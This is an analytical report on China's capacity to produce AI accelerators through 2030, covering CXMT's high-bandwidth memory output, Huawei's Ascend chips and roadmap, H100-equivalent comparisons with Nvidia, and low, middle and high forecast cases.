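Multiplying the monthly rate at the end of 2026 by twelve would give 360,000 wafers, more than three times the number that could contribute to chips in 2026. By 2028, raising yield from 25% to 50% would increase output as much as adding 100,000 wafers a month at the lower yield.

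The latest reported yield is close to what SemiAnalysis assumed. Reuters' sources say 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E is usable, against about 70% at SK Hynix. At those rates, SK Hynix gets nearly three times as many stacks from the same number of equally dense dies. One source said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in testing and would cost more than comparable foreign products. CXMT has sent customers a second version with changes meant to improve yield. Samsung is already selling HBM4 and has sent customers samples of HBM4E.

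The differing reports of when CXMT began making HBM3E probably describe different stages of production. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making it in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called this "risk production", which means running wafers before the process has passed all its tests, and suggested that mass production could follow in 2027. Reuters expected limited production by the end of 2026, which would come between risk production and mass production. A forecast should not treat any of these reports as evidence of large-scale supply.

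CXMT has plenty of money to expand. Cheng (2026) reports in *China chipmaker CXMT jumps 466% after record-breaking Shanghai IPO* that its July 2026 share offering raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion). That was nearly twice the 29.5 billion yuan the company had planned to spend from the offering. Its third-quarter revenue was 118.7 billion yuan, about seven times that of a year earlier, according to Zhang (2026) in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. Wang (2026) argues in the DIGITIMES article *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* that CXMT's profits give it more resources for HBM.

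The same profits also give CXMT a reason to avoid HBM, because they come almost entirely from ordinary memory. Wang and colleagues calculate that a CXMT wafer made into ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as one made into HBM, and ordinary DRAM currently has higher margins. The company's prospectus did not mention HBM. In September, CXMT announced a 35 billion yuan investment, partly funded by excess proceeds from the share sale, but Yicai Global's *CXMT to Invest USD5.2 Billion to Enhance R&D, Memory Wafer Testing Capabilities* (2026) describes it as money for wafer testing and new products. Better testing would help with HBM, since one bad die spoils a stack, but it would help with ordinary memory too.

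SemiAnalysis's growth figures therefore assume that the Chinese government will push CXMT to make more HBM than it would choose to. If CXMT used half of its end-2026 capacity for HBM, it would produce about 27 million stacks a year, even at a 25% yield. But it could not switch that many wafers quickly, because it would need many more machines to make the vertical connections.

Other Chinese companies have added little HBM so far. XMC, a subsidiary of the flash memory maker YMTC, makes HBM wafers for Huawei, and SJSemi packages them, but this operation was still at research scale in August 2025. The Chinese government is pressing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with XMC and two smaller makers, JHICC and Swaysure, according to research cited in Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*. YMTC also plans to use about half of a new factory for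 DRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. These plans matter mainly for the end of the decade. Epoch AI thinks CXMT alone could have capacity for about 300,000 HBM wafers a month by 2030, ten times its capacity at the end of 2026.

### What a chip loses with LPDDR

The 950PR's memory is slow and, in a purported photograph, sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM, so Epoch AI infers that it is something like LPDDR. It could also be a special kind of DRAM that CXMT designed for the chip. Either way, the 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth (the rate at which data can reach the processor).

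How much that matters depends on whether the chip is handling prefill or decode, the two phases of running a language model. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It reads each of the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and uses it for every token, or piece of a word, in the prompt. In decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it has to read the weights again, along with the KV cache, a stored record of the conversation.

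Suppose the weights take one byte each and every token needs two operations per weight. Both versions of the Ascend 950 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second at this precision. To keep the arithmetic units busy, the chip must use each weight it reads for at least

$$\frac{10^{15}}{2 \times 4 \times 10^{12}} = 125 \text{ tokens}$$

on the 950DT, which reads 4 terabytes a second, and for about 310 tokens on the 950PR, which reads 1.6. A prompt of a few thousand tokens easily passes both thresholds, so the cheaper memory costs little in prefill.

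In decode, each user needs only one token at a time, so the operator has to serve more than 300 users together to keep a 950PR busy, compared with 125 for a 950DT. Both numbers are higher in practice because the chip must also read a separate KV cache for each user. Each user also gets tokens more slowly from a 950PR. If the chip has to read 50 GB of weights for each token, the limit is 32 tokens a second per user, compared with 80 on a 950DT.

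Patel and colleagues judged in 2025 that LPDDR was unsuitable for leading language models trained with modern reinforcement learning and for serving models at large scale. Reinforcement learning involves a great deal of decoding because the model generates huge numbers of answers. Their judgement seems right for decode but too harsh for prefill. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has almost the same arithmetic rate and bandwidth as the 950PR, and Epoch AI suspects that American AI companies may use the Nvidia chip for prefill.

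A data centre can pair 950PRs for prefill with 950DTs for decode, but replacing all its HBM chips with 950PRs would make it much slower. In Epoch AI's mix of Huawei chips for 2026, the 950PR accounts for half of the chips but only about 31% of their combined memory bandwidth.

### Whether memory or logic runs out first

Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI say that HBM limits Huawei's production, while Liang and Li attribute the limit to SMIC's 7 nm-class lines. The table compares the inputs for Huawei in 2026, assuming that Huawei gets 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month for dies like the Ascend 950's and that 80% of packages work.

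| Input | Chips it could support in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Logic dies, at 0.26 defects per cm² | 4.8 million |
| Logic dies, at 0.50 defects per cm² | 1.8 million |
| HBM from all sources | 750,000 |
| Chinese HBM only | 240,000 |
| LPDDR, from a tenth of CXMT's wafers | about 4 million |

For chips that use HBM, memory runs out before processors do. Even with poor logic yields, Huawei could make more than twice as many processors as it has HBM for. The gap was even wider in a 2025 estimate by Patel and colleagues, who calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM but only about 300,000 with HBM from CXMT.

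The behaviour of the companies and governments involved also suggests a shortage of memory. CXMT is going ahead with a product even though it has to scrap or rework most of the units. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers had raised AI chip prices by 20–50% as memory costs rose. In trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This may also point to a shortage, though Beijing may simply have asked for what it thought it could get.

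At typical densities and an 80% yield, CXMT could make the memory for all 750,000 of the 950PR chips with about 5,000 wafers a month, less than 2% of its capacity, so something other than memory must be limiting their number. It may be demand, since customers need HBM chips for decode, and a shortage of those limits how many prefill chips such as the 950PR are worth buying. Or Huawei may be unable to get enough wafers from SMIC, as Liang and Li's account would suggest.

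Their account fits smaller designers better than it fits Huawei. On Epoch AI's assumptions, other companies get a quarter of CXMT's HBM, enough for only about 70,000 chips in 2026 at four stacks each. Yet T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together sold about 380,000 chips in the first half of the year. Many of those must have used stockpiled HBM or another kind of memory, and for designs without HBM, SMIC's production capacity could easily be scarcer than memory. Popa (2026) notes in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that Cambricon's third-quarter sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened, but a shortage of either wafers or memory could explain that.

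HBM is therefore the better basis for estimating how many Ascends with HBM Huawei can make in 2026. SMIC's wafer supply may well limit the output of some other Chinese designers. More wafers from SMIC would probably mean more chips from those designers and perhaps more 950PRs, but they would not lead to more 950DTs.

Packaging should not limit how many chips with HBM Huawei can make this year. Nobody has published a good figure for China's advanced packaging capacity, and Epoch AI assumes it isn't a constraint, but past output gives a minimum. Patel and colleagues' count of 805,000 Ascends in 2025 implies that Huawei's suppliers started about 1 million packages with HBM, if 80% of them worked. At the same yield, the 750,000 chips with HBM in the 2026 estimate would need only about 940,000 packages. The 950DTs among them are also easier to package than the 910C because they have half as many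 memory stacks and 40% less logic silicon.

The 950PR adds about 940,000 packages, which would nearly double the total from 2025 if it uses the same lines. The chip may not need those lines for its memory, which appears to sit further from the logic dies. China's large packaging companies, such as JCET and Tongfu, also face fewer export controls than SMIC. Packaging is more likely to become a problem later in the decade, because Huawei plans to get most of its performance gains by putting more silicon into each package.

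Memory should remain the tighter limit on Huawei's HBM chips through 2027. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about Huawei's share, Chinese HBM would support about 800,000 chips like the 950DT in 2027 at a 25% yield, or 1.6 million at 50%. Even the pessimistic estimate for logic production is higher, at 1.8 million chips. In 2028, the range for HBM would be 1.4 million to 2.8 million chips, so logic could become the tighter limit if CXMT's yields improve and SMIC's do not. Huawei's later chips will need more logic silicon and faster memory than the 950DT, so actual chip numbers will probably be lower.

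## Converting chips into computing power

Huawei's chips and Nvidia's differ so much in speed that comparing their output requires a common unit. The usual choice is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which divides a chip's peak arithmetic rate by that of Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, so the comparison also has to fix a precision, meaning the number of bits in each number. Epoch AI uses 8 bits:

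$$\text{H100e per chip} = \frac{\text{dense 8-bit rate}}{1{,}979 \text{ TFLOPS}}$$

One TFLOPS is a trillion operations a second, and one PFLOPS is a thousand TFLOPS. A "dense" rate excludes the speedup from skipping zeros, which can double the figure a manufacturer advertises.

### Rebuilding the 2026 total

The Ascend 950 can do 1 PFLOPS at 8 bits, so it counts as about half an H100. The older 910C has no native 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI divides its 16-bit rate by the H100's 16-bit rate of 989 TFLOPS. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists the 910C at up to 800 TFLOPS, or about 0.8 of an H100.

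| Chip | Chips in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950, both versions | 1.07 million | 0.51 | 541,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.81 | 348,000 |
| All Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 889,000 |

This is within about 1% of Epoch AI's figure of 880,000, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the edge of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share is only 6%.

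The 910C scores higher than its successor, the 950, because the 950 has 40% less logic silicon and its main advantage is support for shorter number formats. A 910C running an 8-bit model still runs at its 16-bit rate, so for that work it is worth only 0.4 of an H100. On this basis, Huawei's 2026 total falls to about 715,000 H100e, or 3% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's own performance claims also suggest that the 950 is not much faster per chip than the 910C. In the keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) said that a system of 8,192 Ascend 950DTs would train models 17 times as fast as a system of 384 910Cs. The larger system has 21 times as many chips, so each 950DT would train about 20% more slowly than a 910C. For inference (running a finished model), Xu said the larger system would be 26.5 times as fast, which would make each 950DT about 24% faster.

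### Other ways to measure the gap

Huawei's position depends on which measure an analyst chooses. These are Epoch AI's figures for the 950DT and Nvidia's B300.

| Measure | B300 | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic | 13.5 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 6.75 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 2 times |
| 4-bit arithmetic per dollar | 0.34 TFLOPS | 0.10 TFLOPS | 3.4 times |
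| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | None |

Decode depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, so a Chinese company that mainly serves chatbots loses less by using Ascend chips than the 4-bit comparison suggests.

The price comparison is weak because there is no authoritative price for the 950DT. Epoch AI assumes $20,000, against $40,000 for a B300. If the 950DT cost $30,000, Nvidia's advantage per dollar would grow to 5 times for arithmetic and 1.5 times for bandwidth. A price that high is plausible, given Reuters' report that Huawei and others raised prices by 20–50% in 2026. The comparison also matters little to buyers in China, who cannot legally import a B300. It matters more in countries where Huawei and Nvidia can both sell.

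Huawei's chips appear to use power less efficiently than Nvidia's. The Atlas 350, a card with a slightly slower version of the 950PR, draws 600 watts, according to TrendForce, and delivers 1.56 PFLOPS at 4 bits, or 2.6 TFLOPS per watt. At that efficiency, a B300 would draw about 5,200 watts, several times its actual consumption. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, the B300's generation.

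Comparing Huawei's total 2026 output with Nvidia's by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed changes the result only modestly. The 240,000 Huawei chips with Chinese HBM have 1.4% as much memory bandwidth as all the chips Nvidia produces that year. All 1.5 million Huawei chips have about four times the bandwidth of those 240,000, or between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's total.

The difference is larger for the output that China could sustain with its own HBM. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 this would be 3.2% of Nvidia's output by bandwidth but only about 1% by arithmetic. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, and its chips would have 9 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory but only 2.9 times as much bandwidth. Nvidia's output would therefore be about 100 times as large by arithmetic (11 × 9) and 32 times as large by bandwidth (11 × 2.9).

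### Connecting thousands of chips

All these figures assume that a chip runs at its peak rate. The useful computing power of a cluster is closer to

$$C_{\text{useful}} = N \times p \times u$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $p$ is the peak rate of each, and $u$ is utilisation, the share of the peak that goes into useful work. Utilisation falls in large training runs because the chips spend time waiting for data from one another. 陈 (2026), in *一文看懂昇腾超节点*, cites Huawei simulations of clusters with 100,000 chips, in which communication can take more than 40% of training time and utilisation is often below 30%.

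Huawei tries to reduce this waiting by joining more chips into a single fast network, or scale-up domain. It needs larger domains than Nvidia because each of its chips has less computing power.

| System | Chips in one domain | Link speed per chip, one direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | On sale |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Up to 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
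| Huawei Ascend 960 system | Up to 4,096 | Not known | 2027 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | On sale |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | Second half of 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | 1.8 TB/s | 2028 |

The link speeds for the 8,192-chip and 72-chip systems are not comparable. In an NVL72 rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at once, whichever chips they send it to. Data leaving the rack slows to about 0.1 TB/s per chip, so Nvidia relies on software to keep the heaviest communication inside the rack. CloudMatrix 384 also lets all its chips communicate at full speed, but Huawei cannot do that for thousands of chips.

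The Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects its chips in a hierarchy, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods in the full system. Each chip can send data into the network at 1 TB/s, but data for a distant chip has to cross several shared links, any of which may be congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei does not publish the bandwidth between the two halves of the system, a figure that would help outsiders judge how well it handles such traffic.

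Mixture-of-experts models suit this design well because they send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. Spreading the experts over more chips gives each weak chip less work and the model more memory. The messages between experts are small, so the bandwidth of each link matters less than how quickly chips can send and receive them. But the software still has to keep most of the traffic local.

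It is also unclear how large Huawei's systems are in practice. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, gives the previous generation's maximum as 1,024 chips. That is the size of one pod in the Atlas 950 design, so customers may be buying single pods while the full system is still to come. Huawei has also scaled back its plan for the next generation. In 2025, Xu promised a system of 15,488 Ascend 960s, but the one Huawei presented in September 2026 has at most 4,096.

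Huawei's comparisons between systems need care. Xu said that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of the Rubin rack that Nvidia planned for 2026. But the SuperPoD fills 160 cabinets and about 1,000 square metres, so Huawei needs about 24 cabinets to match one Nvidia rack. The SuperPoD also uses 114 times as many chips as the rack. Xu's figures imply that one Rubin chip has about 17 times the computing power of an Ascend 950.

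In another Huawei simulation, a 100,000-chip cluster built from 4,096-chip systems had 2.75 times the utilisation of one built from 8-chip servers, according to e-works' *智启新未来，打造智能世界的硅基黑土地*, which carries the text of Huawei's September 2026 announcement. If communication takes 40% of training time, removing all of it would make training only 1.67 times as fast. For a gain of 2.75 times, communication would have to take at least 64% of the time in the slower cluster, or something else would have to improve as well. The baseline in this simulation was probably much worse than the one in the headline figures, so real customers may gain less.

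### Failures

A cluster with more chips also has more failures. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every 26 minutes. Matching a cluster of B300s at 4-bit arithmetic takes nearly seven times as many Ascend 950s, so the Huawei cluster would have nearly seven times as many failures if the chips were equally reliable. After a failure in training, the operator may have to restart from a saved copy, and every chip in the run loses time.

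Optical connections are another weak point, and large Huawei systems need tens of thousands of them. For the Ascend 960 system, Huawei has developed optical units that sit a few centimetres from the chip. 杨 (2026), in *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术*, reports that 5,500 of these units replace 48,000 ordinary optical modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. That is over 130 watts per chip, a large saving compared with the 600 watts of an Atlas 350.

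Huawei also says that the new optics double the time between failures and that the system is available 99.8% of the time, which would mean about 18 hours out of service a year. A 100,000-chip training run would need about 24 such systems, and if they failed independently, all 24 would be working only about 95% of the time. The 960 system has not yet been through the years of customer use that would test Huawei's figures.

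### Software and experience with real models

Software can change a chip's real performance as much as a new hardware generation does. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which one Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another, on about the same hardware and at about the same speed for each user. That nearly fivefold difference is close to the B300's 6.75-times advantage over the 950, so a chip's peak rate is a poor guide to its performance when it is badly programmed.

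Most AI developers write code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. Nvidia has spent years fixing problems that leading AI companies found by pushing its chips to their limits, while Huawei has had fewer demanding users. Epoch AI therefore thinks the real gap between the two companies' chips is wider than the H100e figures suggest.

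Huawei is trying to attract more developers to CANN. Huawei (2026) announced that it had made all of CANN's components openly available, with support for widely used tools such as PyTorch and vLLM. The Ascend 950 also supports the style of parallel programming that CUDA depends on, which should make it easier to move existing code. Chinese AI companies have a strong reason to help because they are short of computing power, and each problem they find lets Huawei improve both CANN and its next chips. But they still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

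DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, has had more success serving models on Huawei's Ascend chips than training them. Early in 2025, Huawei's engineers spent months helping the Ascend 910B and 910C keep up with demand for DeepSeek's R1 model. But according to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its planned R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. It is unclear from that account whether software, chip failures or slow links were to blame.

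DeepSeek has since said that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This is good evidence that the 950 works for large-scale serving, but much weaker evidence about training. An operator can serve a model with many separate groups of chips, so a fault in one group affects only some users, but a large training run needs thousands of chips to stay synchronized for weeks.

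There is more evidence that customers are using Huawei's large systems than about the utilisation they achieve, which deployment counts do not measure. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), up from about 300 a year earlier. If all had the full 384 chips, they would contain about 400,000 910Cs.

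### Huawei's roadmap

In September 2026, Huawei split the Ascend 960 into two versions and moved up both launch dates. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the 960DT will launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. As with the 950, the DT version is for training and generating answers.

| Chip | Date in 2025 plan | Current date | Peak 4-bit rate | Memory bandwidth |
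|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | In production since Q1 2026 | 2 PFLOPS | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | Q4 2026 | 2 PFLOPS | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | About 4 PFLOPS | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 | Probably about 8 PFLOPS | Not known |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 8 PFLOPS in 2025 plan, now perhaps 14 | 14.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 | None | 2029 | Twice that of the 970 | Not known |
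| Ascend 990 | None | 2030 | Not known | Not known |

Some of these speeds are inferences. The 4,096-chip system has a 4-bit peak of 16 EFLOPS (16,000 PFLOPS), or about 4 PFLOPS per chip. Its petabyte of HBM suggests that it uses the 960DT, which has 288 GB of memory per chip according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Shilov's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026) puts the 960PR's 4-bit performance at double what observers expected, and the 2025 plan had promised 4 PFLOPS.

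The 14 PFLOPS figure for the 970 comes from Epoch AI's summary of the new roadmap. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) put the target at a sevenfold improvement over two generations, up from fourfold in the 2025 plan. They attribute much of the gain to a design that favours low-precision arithmetic. H100e uses 8-bit rates, so an H100e total would not include the extra 4-bit speed.

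Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, the ratio of Rubin's 35 PFLOPS to the Ascend 950's 2 PFLOPS. If the 960DT arrives on its new, earlier schedule, the ratio will instead be about 9 for most of the year.

The lag in years changes less, and it depends on the measure.

| Performance level | When Nvidia reached it | Huawei's 2025 plan | Huawei's current plan | Lag now |
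|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 PFLOPS at 8 bits | 2022, with the H100 | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | 4 to 5 years |
| About 8 PFLOPS at 4 bits | Late 2024, with the B200 | Q4 2028 | Q3 2027 | Just under 3 years |
| 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth | Late 2024, with the B200 | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | Just over 2 years |

Epoch AI originally found that Huawei would stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. A week after the new roadmap, Somala and Bye still put the lag at around four years. That is still about right for arithmetic, although Huawei may be less than three years behind at 4 bits. Even if the 960PR matched the B200's arithmetic, it would not be an equal replacement, because it is specialised for processing prompts. The lag in memory bandwidth was already shorter and has shrunk further.

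All of this assumes that Huawei keeps to its schedule and can make the chips in quantity. The 950PR entered production on time, but "ready" in Huawei's announcement may not mean large shipments. The 960DT also needs twice as much memory as the largest 950DT, and that memory must be faster than what Chinese factories now make in volume. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that Huawei admits it cannot meet demand and that some of its new figures still need to be confirmed by a datasheet. Liu Gang, a Chinese economist quoted by Ma, similarly says that the clever design emphasized in the roadmap is "not enough if manufacturing capacity cannot keep up".

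Huawei must get most of its gains before 2030 from larger packages, but TSMC is enlarging Nvidia's packages too. The largest package TSMC can make should grow from 5.5 times the maximum size of a single die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

### LogicFolding

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack one logic die on another, which it calls LogicFolding. This could roughly double the number of transistors per square millimetre of footprint without finer lithography. The factory uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on the two dies directly and allows far more connections than the solder bumps in an HBM stack. Designers can therefore divide a single block of circuitry between the two layers. Some signals then take a short vertical path instead of a long one across the die, which saves time and energy.

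Stacking could also ease a limit on memory connections, which sit along the edges of a die. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples its room for arithmetic but only doubles the room for these connections. If Huawei could bond memory directly above the logic, the connections could cover the whole surface. Stacking logic alone makes the problem worse, because it adds arithmetic without lengthening the edges.

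Huawei is trying the method on phone chips first. For its 2026 Kirin, it reports 54% more transistors per unit of area, 41% less power and a 13% higher top speed. However, the last two gains come from different settings. Huawei measured the power saving with the new chip at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts and the old one at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts. A chip's switching power is roughly proportional to its clock speed and the square of its voltage:

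$$\frac{2.5}{2.75} \times \left(\frac{0.9}{1.1}\right)^2 \approx 0.61$$

The lower settings therefore account for 39 of the 41 percentage points. The saving is still useful if, as Huawei says, the chip does the same work, but a customer cannot get the saving and the higher speed at the same time.

Yield is the main obstacle to using LogicFolding in AI chips. If a factory bonds whole wafers together without sorting the dies, both dies in a stack have to work. The table uses the earlier illustrative defect density of 0.26 per square centimetre and ignores bonding failures.

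| Die | Area | Yield of one die | Yield of a two-die stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% | 49% |
| Ascend 950 logic die | 400 mm² | 35% | 12% |
| Die near the maximum size | 800 mm² | 12% | Under 2% |

Bonding two whole wafers of Ascend 950 dies would produce about 18 working stacks. If the factory cut out and tested the dies first, it could combine the good ones into about 50 stacks, but it would have to align and bond them individually. Stacking also makes cooling harder, because heat from one layer has to escape through or past the other. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an AI chip draws hundreds. Even in its Kirin phone chip, Huawei stacks only the most critical parts of the circuit.

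China is better placed in bonding than in lithography. YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its flash memory, and US controls do not cover most bonding machines. The Dutch company Besi, a leading supplier, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half. However, China still faces controls on some of the etching and deposition machines it would need for taller stacks. Logic is also harder to stack than flash memory because it runs hotter and tolerates fewer defects.

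Huawei plans to first use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip in 2030, with the Ascend 990. Its density target for phone chips rises from 292 million transistors per square millimetre in 2030 to 400 million in 2031, which it compares to a 1.4 nm process. Two layers at its 2025 density would hold about 310 million per square millimetre, so reaching the 2031 target would require a third layer, a denser process or both.

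Nvidia may stack logic dies in its AI chips before Huawei does, reportedly starting with its Feynman generation in 2028. If both layers use TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process, Feynman will have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre. Huawei's 2028 Ascend chips will have a single layer with about 137 million per square millimetre, so Nvidia's density lead would grow from about two times to nearly four just before Huawei releases its first stacked AI chip.

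## Putting a forecast together and checking it against others

A forecast to 2030 can start from memory, because HBM will probably limit Chinese output until at least 2028. The forecast worked out here covers all Chinese designers, but only chips with Chinese-made processors and memory. It excludes smuggled HBM and the foreign stockpile, so it estimates what China could keep producing if both ran out. Output in H100e is

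$$C = W \times 1.25 \times Y \times 1.1 \times 0.8 \times E + N \times p$$

$W$ is the number of HBM wafers that CXMT starts in time for the year's chips. Each wafer holds about 1.25 terabytes before losses, and $Y$ is the share that ends up in working stacks. The factor 1.1 adds XMC's output, and 0.8 is the packaging yield. $E$ is the number of H100e that designers get from each terabyte of HBM. $N$ is the number of chips without HBM, and $p$ is their average performance.

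### Low, middle and high cases

SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to have capacity for 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026. CXMT looks late, since it had planned to launch HBM3 in the first half of the year but had placed no orders for mass production by June, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. The middle case therefore delays SemiAnalysis's schedule by six months, and the low case delays it by a year.

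That schedule ends at 100,000 wafers a month in late 2028. The high case extends it to 300,000 by the end of 2030, which Epoch AI considers reasonable. The other two cases extend it to 200,000 before applying their delays. The 200,000 figure is about a third of the 600,000 DRAM wafers a month that Goldman Sachs thinks CXMT could exceed once its new plants are complete, according to Financial News' *China's 10-Year Semiconductor Self-Reliance Battle* (2026).

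| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM wafers for 2027 chips | 111,000 | 235,000 | 385,000 |
| HBM wafers for 2028 chips | 385,000 | 536,000 | 726,000 |
| HBM wafers for 2030 chips | 1.26 million | 1.55 million | 2.5 million |
| HBM yield in 2027, 2028 and 2030 | 25%, 30%, 40% | 30%, 40%, 50% | 40%, 50%, 60% |
| H100e per terabyte in 2027 and 2028 | 4.4, 3.5 | 4.4, 3.5 | 4.4, 3.5 |
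| H100e per terabyte in 2030 | 5.25 | 7 | 10.5 |
| Chips without HBM each year | 375,000 | 750,000 | 1.5 million |

The figures for H100e per terabyte come from Huawei's roadmap. The 96 GB version of the Ascend 950DT provides 5.3 H100e per terabyte, while the 288 GB 960DT provides 3.5. The forecast splits the HBM evenly between them in 2027 and uses only the 960DT in 2028. For 2030, the high case uses Epoch AI's guess that the Ascend 980 will have 384 GB of memory and do 16 PFLOPS at 4 bits, and assumes half that rate at 8 bits. The middle case assumes two thirds of that performance, and the low case assumes half.

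The estimate for chips without HBM starts from Huawei's plan for 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026. The middle case keeps that number constant, and the other cases halve or double it. Each chip counts as about 0.5 H100e in 2027, 1 in 2028 and 2 in 2030. The totals are slightly low because they omit other designers' chips without HBM.

For example, in the middle case for 2028, 536,000 wafers provide about 236,000 terabytes of memory after all losses. At 3.5 H100e per terabyte, that gives 825,000 H100e. The 750,000 chips without HBM add about 760,000 H100e.

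| Chinese output, million H100e | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 1.6 | 7.5 |
| High | 1.5 | 2.9 | 20 |
| Part of the middle case that uses HBM | 0.3 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

The low and high cases assume that everything goes badly or everything goes well, so they are less likely than the middle case.

In the middle case, all Chinese designers together produce less in 2027 than the 880,000 H100e estimated for Huawei alone in 2026. The forecast falls because the 2026 estimate relies on foreign memory, without which Huawei's total would be about 500,000 H100e. Actual output might not fall in 2027 if Chinese companies smuggle enough HBM or if some of the old stockpile remains.

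The early launch of the Ascend 960DT doesn't help total output while HBM is scarce. In the middle case, chips with HBM would provide 410,000 H100e if designers put all of 2027's HBM into 96 GB 950DTs, but only 270,000 if they put it all into 960DTs. Huawei may still prefer the 960DT because its larger memory means fewer chips have to be connected to hold a large model.

The forecast also has to fit within SMIC's wafer supply. On N+3, each H100e takes about four working dies of 400 square millimetres. The high case for 2028 would need between 24,000 and 62,000 wafers a month, depending on defect density. SMIC could probably supply that, since Patel and colleagues expected it to have 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027.

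By 2030, logic could become the constraint. With N+4's higher density, the middle case needs 51,000 to 133,000 wafers a month, and the high case needs 139,000 to 362,000. Goldman Sachs expects SMIC to add 30,000 to 50,000 wafers of monthly capacity each year through 2031, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*. At that rate, SMIC would grow from about 60,000 at the end of 2026 to between 180,000 and 260,000 at the end of 2030. The high case is therefore possible only if both SMIC and CXMT have good yields.

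### The inputs that matter most

The next table shows how the forecast changes when one input moves from its low to its high value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input changed | Total in 2028, million H100e | Total in 2030, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| None (middle case) | 1.6 | 7.5 |
| HBM wafers | 1.4–1.9 | 6.3–11.1 |
| HBM yield | 1.4–1.8 | 6.3–8.7 |
| H100e per terabyte of HBM | 1.6–2.0* | 6.0–10.5 |
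| Chips without HBM | 1.2–2.3 | 6.7–9.0 |
| More SMIC wafers | No change | No change |

*The upper figure assumes that designers put all the HBM into 96 GB 950DTs.

The number of chips without HBM matters most in 2028. It is also one of the hardest inputs to forecast, because it depends on both customer demand for prefill chips and how many Huawei can make. These chips are poor at generating answers, so the H100e total overstates their value to a company that needs a balanced cluster.

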